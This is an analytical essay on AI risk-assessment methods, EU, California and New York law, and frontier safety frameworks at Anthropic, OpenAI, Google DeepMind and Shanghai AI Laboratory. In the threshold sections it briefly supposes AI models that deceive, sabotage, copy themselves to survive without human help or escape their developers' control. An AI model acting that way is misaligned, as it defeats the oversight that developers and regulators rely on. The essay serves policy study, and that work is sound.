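Evidence on how consistently people rate risks comes mostly from outside AI. An eight2late post describes research by David Budescu and colleagues, who found that people can interpret verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when given written guidelines on what the words mean. The post also reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a writer on risk measurement, in which 75% of answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4.

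That clustering matters because many organisations multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. If both scores follow Hubbard's pattern and are independent, about 56% of risks will score 9, 12 or 16. Two assessors who differ by one point on each scale can give the same risk a 9 and a 16, enough to move it from the middle of a list to the top. These results are second-hand and fairly old, and a team that trains together may do better, but they give reason to doubt that a 4 from one company means the same as a 4 from another.

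Murphy and Matthews propose 64 factors that an assessor can check to reduce the guesswork. To rate how likely a biased decision is, for example, the assessor checks whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new and how diverse the affected population is. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each factor that applies. Exposure of sensitive data gets an impact rating of at least 4 if the system has many users and the data are very sensitive and very valuable.

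These questions are easier to audit than a bare "4", and they leave a record that a reviewer can dispute. The arithmetic is less convincing. Sensitive data are often valuable, so one fact about the data may add two points. Murphy and Matthews reply that small overlaps hardly matter when scores are added, but their final formula multiplies:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

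Raising the impact rating from 3 to 4 raises the risk score by a third. If control effectiveness gets the top rating of 5, the score is zero, however likely and severe the harm. This conflicts with Kaplan and Garrick's point that safeguards never reduce a risk to zero. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that organisations still need to test the method, and that some factors may be more dangerous in combination than separately.

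### The case for process standards

The clearest advantage of the standards is that they assign responsibility. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and staff to know who does what. Even an excellent estimate of the danger will not protect patients if nobody at the hospital has the authority to switch off a faulty system. Written records also let a later investigator see what the hospital knew and who approved the system.

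Flexibility is useful too, because NIST intends its framework for organisations of every size and in every sector. A single compulsory method would probably require more analysis than a small clinic could staff, but not enough for a company that trains the most advanced models. Lawmakers have also left room for choice. For example, the EU Code of Practice accepts qualitative as well as quantitative estimates.

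*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) is highly critical of risk matrices, but acknowledges that they are simple and seem intuitive, and that people favour them when data are scarce. Talbot finds them effective for getting timely results in a facilitated workshop. For a new AI system with no record of incidents, an hour's group discussion using a matrix may bring up dangers that no individual had thought of.

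Missing data is a weaker argument for bands than it seems, however. An assessor who puts a risk in the 10–50% band is estimating a probability, with no more data than someone who writes down a number. The band avoids the false precision of "9%", but so does a range. From an estimate of "3% to 20%", the hospital could see that its evidence is not enough to decide whether risk A belongs in the "low" row or the one above, while the label "low" does not show that uncertainty.

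Standards of this kind can accommodate more explicit estimates. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide to technology risks, including those from AI, that encourages organisations to quantify risk scenarios in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. Organisations can also assign bands after a detailed analysis, as in Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI. A hospital could keep its matrix and print the estimates beside each rating. Its directors would see "low: 9%, $9 million" next to "medium: 11%, $1.1 million", and could put the faulty update first.

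## What risk assessments do laws demand of AI developers?

Following the NIST framework or an ISO standard is usually voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is legally binding. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as the skin-cancer system, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. California and New York have passed narrower laws for developers of the most advanced models.

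### The AI Act's four levels of risk

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels, mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes systems at the top level, "unacceptable risk", as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. The Act bans nine practices at this level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level, "high risk", covers uses that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. At the third level, which includes most chatbots, providers mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The lowest level, which includes spam filters, carries almost no duties.

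A product can also be high-risk because of the safety law that already applies to it. The skin-cancer system is high-risk for this reason, since it is a medical device that an outside body has to approve.

Under this arrangement, nobody has to estimate a probability to find out which rules apply. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the categories are broad and the Act lacks a clear method for assessing how large a risk is in a concrete situation. They propose building realistic scenarios and examining the hazard, exposure and vulnerability in each, as climate researchers do.

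For example, a tool that ranks 30 applicants for a manager who reads every application is high-risk, and so is one that automatically rejects two million people a year. A general chatbot that millions of people consult about chest pains is normally at the third level, because its provider doesn't sell it for medical use.

The Act makes some allowance for context. Article 6 exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, though the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Fixed levels let a small company look up its duties without hiring a risk analyst. Lawmakers have in effect made a rough estimate of the risk of each use in advance, and only high-risk systems then get a detailed assessment. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but if the estimate is too low, as it may be for the chatbot, the detailed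 assessment never happens.

### The duty to manage risk in Article 9

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, along with any that come to light after the system is on sale. To reduce these risks, it first changes the design, then adds safeguards, and then informs and trains users, which is much the same order as in Guide 51. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the Act doesn't define an acceptable level, so the provider decides.

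For the skin-cancer system, the provider would have to consider doctors accepting the output unchecked, if that is foreseeable. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to consider part of the path from a misreading to a late diagnosis, but not to set out that path. Although the Act defines risk by probability and severity, Article 9 doesn't require a figure for either.

Article 9 does require the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, such as missing no more than 5% of cancers on any skin type. This threshold limits the probability of error, but the probability of harm also depends on how often a doctor catches the error and how quickly the cancer grows. A laboratory test of the software doesn't measure either of these.

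The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If doctors who rely on the system gradually lose the skill to judge lesions themselves, the provider could argue that the hospital is responsible.

### Which duties apply in December 2026?

No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026, and the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates from which Article 9 will apply.

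| Duty under the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Takes effect in December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | Providers have until August 2027 |
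| Article 9, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, for high-risk systems in products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

The 2028 date applies to the skin-cancer system because it is a medical device. Its provider may end up with fewer duties under the Act than other providers, because the amendments let the Commission limit how the Act applies where medical device law already has similar requirements for AI.

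For now, the Act's most demanding risk assessments are those for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the detail is in a separate Code of Practice.

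### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code, which came out in July 2025. It is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

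*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides risk assessment into a sequence of numbered "measures". A provider must complete the whole sequence at least once before it puts a model on the market.

**Identification (Measure 2.1)** requires the company to list the systemic risks that the model could pose, using the Code's categories, past incidents and information from regulators. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

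**Scenarios (Measure 2.2).** For each risk, the company writes "appropriate" scenarios. One might be that criminals use the model to find a flaw in a power utility's software, enter its control network and cut off a city's power. The company decides how many to write and in how much detail.

**Evaluations (Measure 3.2).** The company tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. It could have the model attack a simulated network, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody predicted. The company also gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and interviews with experts, and uses it to design the tests.

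**Risk modelling (Measure 3.3).** The company now models the risk, starting from its scenarios and using what it has learned. The chapter's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk could materialise. In the power cut example, one pathway might be that an attacker gets access to the model, finds the flaw, gets past the electricity company's defences and causes the blackout.

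**Estimation (Measure 3.4).** The company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can express the result as a probability distribution, a score or a risk matrix, in numbers or in words.

Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria that it has written itself. These normally consist of tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must add a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards.

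Under Measure 4.2, the company can go ahead if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment.

The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has to include information that a risk matrix alone doesn't provide: a description of the risk modelling results, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for going ahead would no longer hold.

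### How well do the steps fit together?

As written, this sequence is close to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, with scenarios first, then probability and severity. It goes further than Article 9 or any of the general standards in making causal analysis part of the procedure, but three of its features weaken that analysis in practice.

First, the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" risk modelling but names no method. This wording has an advantage, because the duty becomes stricter as techniques improve, without anyone amending the text. Samwald and colleagues describe the best methods as an "evolving challenge", and a method fixed in 2025 might look poor by now. But the wording works only if people agree on what the state of the art is. One provider could submit a fault tree with a probability on every branch, and another could submit two pages of prose about what an attacker might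 do. The Code contains no test the AI Office could use to decide whether the second provider had done enough.

Estimates are also hard to compare because the Code, like the NIST framework, does not prescribe a format. For the same power-cut scenario, one company could report a "moderate" risk (one of the Code's examples), while another could report a yearly probability of 1–3% with damage of €1–10 billion. An official could add the numerical estimate, but not the "moderate" rating, to the estimate for another model.

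The most important weakness is in the acceptance criteria. Under Measure 4.1, providers must define their tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. The company with the hacking model might set its next tier at "breaks into a simulated industrial network without human help". If the model fails that test by a safe margin, the company can treat the risk as acceptable.

If the company opened the model to everyone instead of 500 vetted security firms, the power cut would become more likely, but the tier, like any capability score, would stay the same. The Code does require the company to consider the risk analysis when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and to carry out a new assessment if the way people use the model changes materially. But it doesn't settle which result should prevail if the capability tier supports release and the estimated risk looks alarming.

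Measure 4.1 also requires the provider to justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. The company could do this by using its pathway model to show that any model below the tier, released to a given number of people with given safeguards, would raise the yearly probability of a major power cut by less than a stated amount. The capability tier would then represent a limit on risk, and would have to change when the number of users or the quality of the safeguards changed. The Code permits this kind of justification but does not require it.

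Capability tiers meet Measure 4.1's requirement that tiers be measurable, unlike tiers based on the probability of an unprecedented power cut. But a company still relies on a belief about that probability when it chooses a tier, even if it doesn't state the belief.

### Enforcement and clarification in 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Answers to the last question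 could be revealing, since a company that had modelled the pathway from hazard to harm could identify the step it had misjudged.

The signatories also meet in a Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently. On 17 July the AI Office told them that analysing how people use a model can be part of the monitoring required after release. Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that this evidence complements pre-release tests and can inform several stages of the assessment. It would be especially useful for the early steps of a pathway model. For example, a provider can count attempts to misuse its model for hacking after release, but can only guess the number before then.

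The same meeting also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' safety policies. Under such a clause, a company could consider releasing a riskier model if competitors had already released unsafe ones. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk when attackers can already get another. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* and Uuk report that the AI Office would allow these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, which Uuk says concern both evidence and procedure. The restriction matters because an acceptance limit that moves whenever a rival exceeds it will not keep total risk down. If five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly probability of a disaster, the total rises by about five points.

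The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, examines who inside a company should be responsible for risk. It distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. A checklist helps companies assign them. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

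These clarifications cover evidence, exceptions and people, but they do not define what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter seem to have foreseen the need for such guidance. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they recommended regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the field develops.

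Critics doubt that the AI Office can check what it receives. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ too much for easy comparison. Providers also focus their evaluations on the ordinary public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to special arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted users more access. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes the broader complaint that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

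Better testing would not meet every objection. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that a safety assessment also contains decisions, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing, that providers do not have to disclose as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them. The paper somewhat understates what the Code already requires, since providers must justify accepting a risk and describe how they decided to go ahead. But it is right that a company can report every test result without explaining why it chose those tests. A published pathway model would expose some of these choices by showing which steps the company had tested and which it had assumed.

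### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The developer must also publish a summary of its assessment when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

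SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more concretely than the AI Act defines systemic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
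- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a minimum severity and outlines how a few scenarios start and end. The phrase "materially contribute" requires a causal link, much as CSET's scheme for recording incidents does. The definition excludes some large harms. If a model ran 100,000 separate frauds that cost their victims $20,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. If a faulty diagnostic model led to 60 deaths, they would not count either, because bad medical advice is not one of the listed scenarios.

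The law describes the likelihood of a risk only as "foreseeable and material", and it sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Each company writes its own thresholds, but once it has published them, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

Supporters see this freedom as a way to learn before regulating more tightly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma, since rules made too early may be ineffective and hard to undo, but waiting could leave society exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check it. The report's thirteen writers, led by Scott Singer, include Ziosi,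 who also helped to chair one of the groups that drafted the EU Code.

The Carnegie report is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice, and it suggests that the "verify" half needs the most work. California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also hasn't settled how much detail a company's framework should contain. Until it does, a company can describe its thresholds without explaining how a model that crossed one would come to kill 50 people.

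The state would need that explanation to make good use of incident reports. Suppose a model breaks into an outside database and does no damage. From the report alone, officials would know only that something had gone wrong. If the developer had also published a pathway in which such a break-in was the third of five steps towards a disaster, officials could treat the report as evidence about the first three steps and ask what would prevent the other two.

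### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The prohibition would have set a legal limit on acceptable risk, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended law drops the prohibition and follows California's approach.

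The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 normally allows 15 days. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi et al. (Carnegie).

The two states differ from the EU most clearly in what a developer must do with its assessment. A signatory to the EU's Code must conclude that the risk is acceptable before it releases a model, whereas a developer in California must describe its process, follow it and publish a summary of the results. The public may learn more from the Californian documents, since the full EU reports go to the AI Office and providers publish summaries only where necessary. The table compares the assessments themselves.

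| Law | Scenario | Causal path | Probability | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Not required, but the provider must consider foreseeable use and misuse | Not required | Part of the definition of risk, with no figure required | Remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider judges the level |
| AI Act, Article 55, for providers that follow the Code | Required for each systemic risk | Required as part of risk modelling, by any state-of-the-art method | Required, but words are enough | Required, with tiers that the provider defines by capability |
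| California's SB 53 | Not required, though the law lists three kinds of incident | Not required | Not required | No legal limit, but the developer must follow its own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Not required, as in California | Not required | Not required | No legal limit, since the amendments removed the ban on unreasonable risk |

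## How do AI companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards?

The EU Code and the laws in California and New York leave developers to decide how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protection. The largest developers set out these thresholds in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. Sixteen AI developers committed to this approach around a 2024 summit in Seoul. Jackson and colleagues place it in a tradition that includes the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks instead of managing them. The companies' thresholds are usually milder, because crossing one normally leads to more protection and only sometimes to a halt.

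The frameworks follow the same basic steps. A company starts with a threat model, an account of how its AI could contribute to a catastrophe and who or what would be responsible. It uses this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic. It then evaluates whether a model has reached that level, adds the safeguards required at that threshold, and decides whether to release the model.

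### One threshold, from threat model to release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy by mid-November. One of the policy's four thresholds concerns existing types of chemical and biological weapons.

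The threat model is a person or small group with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and use such a weapon but lacks the skill. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" these people to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly".

Anthropic does not name a test that would settle whether a model needs stronger safeguards. It used to specify its evaluations in advance, but stopped in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. It now weighs all the evidence it has, including results from uplift trials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referred to "concerning results" from the biology trials in a reply that the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

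Evaluations can also miss some of a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as asking for several answers and keeping the best. It thought the effect was probably small. But a determined attacker would use those techniques, so a test without them can make a model look safer than it is. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, released in 2026, had reached the threshold for existing weapons.

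For a model over this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Automated classifiers scan conversations and block dangerous ones, with exemptions for trusted users. Staff and paid outsiders look for ways to get around the classifiers. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

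Anthropic says these measures should allow a developer to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. This standard therefore considers the likelihood of harm, although the threshold itself is based on ability. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

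Anthropic bases the decision to go ahead on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report estimates the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with releases. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but it publishes an extra analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

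### When does a threshold oblige a company to stop?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Its current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

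Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The promises apply to models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. In any other situation it may pause, but the policy does not require it to.

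Anthropic's policy also has a marginal-risk clause of the kind the EU's AI Office wants to restrict. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is plausible, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. They could once treat crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards as a broken promise, whereas now it may only call for a better explanation in the next Risk Report.

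It is also unclear whether SB 53's penalties apply to this policy, because Anthropic addresses that law's definitions in separate compliance documents. Calvin describes the framework in those documents as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei also defends this as flexibility.

### What do Anthropic's four thresholds measure?

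| Threshold | Ability or use it measures | Severity | Likelihood | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with a basic technical education | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | No figure | Not included |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Doing the work of a scarce, world-leading specialist for a well-funded team | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No figure | Not included |
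| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Ability to act independently and deceive, together with reliance on the system and its access to sensitive assets | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe | Sabotage must be "plausible" | Included through reliance and access |
| Automated research and development | Replacing research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | None stated | No figure for harm | Not included |

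Only the misalignment threshold, which concerns models that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, depends directly on how people use the model. A model could cross it without becoming more capable if a company gave it access to more sensitive systems.

The severity column is vaguer than it once was. In the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and counted only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with examples such as threats to human existence. The broader definition allows for indirect harm, but makes it harder to dispute a claim that an outcome falls short of a catastrophe.

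Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two of the thresholds. In 2025, the upper weapons threshold covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon. The scenario is a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates but, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new threshold looks narrower, because a model that saved a state programme months of routine work might have counted under the 2025 wording but would not count now unless it could also do the specialist's job.

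The baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each new model with the one before, find only a small increase in danger every time, and never reach the threshold.

The other change concerns the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or if it expects the pace to double, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

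Anthropic explains "doubled" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase overall. Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less.

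The July revision clarified that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have reduced the yearly increase from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools kept it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, because a 9-fold increase equals two successive 3-fold increases, but it is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration.

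Anthropic concedes that this threshold has been difficult to apply. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out the previous version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, AI was making Anthropic's internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February Risk Report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

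### Thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up new routes. "Severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. In November 2026, it added safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

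OpenAI's High threshold for weapons is close to Anthropic's threshold for existing weapon types. A model meets the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. The framework's definitions include the size of the harm, but the threshold does not depend on how many novices would try or how many people have access to the model.

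The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Including expected harm brings the threshold closer to a measure of risk, because calculating it requires knowing how many people the model could reach and how often someone would use it to manipulate them. However, the framework does not give a figure for the expected harm, so the assessor has to judge when a model has reached the level.

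The companies differ in how they treat cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for them, and the EU Code requires signatories to assess them, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic says the policy covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other documents deal with further legal requirements.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Developers can release a model in the green zone routinely, with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone calls for halting development, release or both.

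The framework's analysis covers the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the threat possible. A model that can find flaws in software would therefore be a greater concern on an open website than inside a closed laboratory. The framework also recommends event trees and fault trees, which assessors can use to connect the environment, the attacker and the capability in one sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions the framework among several independent proposals for managing these risks. One of the paper's many authors, Brian Tse, works at Concordia AI.

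### Is capability a good proxy for risk?

Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores leave out much of what determines risk, including how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how they would turn the model's help into harm. A score may not isolate one capability, since success on a test can depend on several. Companies also tend to measure the steps toward a disaster that they have tests for, which may not be the most important ones. Jackson and colleagues want assessors to look at the whole system, including the tools and interfaces around a model, because a model that can only write text is less dangerous than the same model with access to a laboratory's equipment.

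An early version of Anthropic's policy set a boundary for models that might copy themselves and survive without human help. A model crossed it by passing at least half the tasks on a list, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that this boundary is hard to express as a risk to society. It suggests stating limits as probabilities instead, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that could not have happened without AI.

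An uplift trial measures how much a model raises a person's chance of success, but the risk also depends on how many people try and whether safeguards keep them from getting help. In an invented example, ten people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The model adds an expected 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 successful attacks a year. It would add only 0.04 if one person tried, or if ten tried and safeguards kept nine of them from getting any help. A perfect uplift trial would give the same result in all three cases, an increase from 1% to 5%.

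Defenders of thresholds can answer much of this criticism. A well-chosen threshold is based on a threat model, so the capability is not arbitrary. Anthropic asks whether a model helps amateurs because it thinks lack of skill stops many of them. A company can also apply the threshold before any harm occurs, and with fewer guesses. In the example, it would have to measure the change in the chance of success, but not estimate how many people will try to make a weapon. That estimate is very uncertain, and a company under commercial pressure might set it too low.

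This seems a good defence of using a threshold to decide when to start protecting a model. A threshold works less well for deciding when the protection is sufficient. Anthropic's standard for safeguards is that catastrophic harm should not become significantly more likely. To judge that, the company has to consider who might attack, how many attackers would get past the classifiers and what they could do next.

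A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low, because a warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed such a threshold. Someone who knew only that a model had crossed the threshold could easily overestimate the risk.

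The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. A capability test would not have detected the gap, because the models' abilities were the same with or without the classifiers. How much the gap added to the risk depends on who the contractors were and what they asked for.

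Anthropic sometimes applies stronger safeguards without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. According to gentic.news, it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new types of weapon but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It had also activated ASL-3 safeguards for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. gentic.news argues that because crossings are hard to measure, companies are otherwise biased towards concluding that none has occurred, and that intermediate warning levels would favour caution. The yellow lines in the Shanghai framework are warning levels of this kind. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible for automated research.

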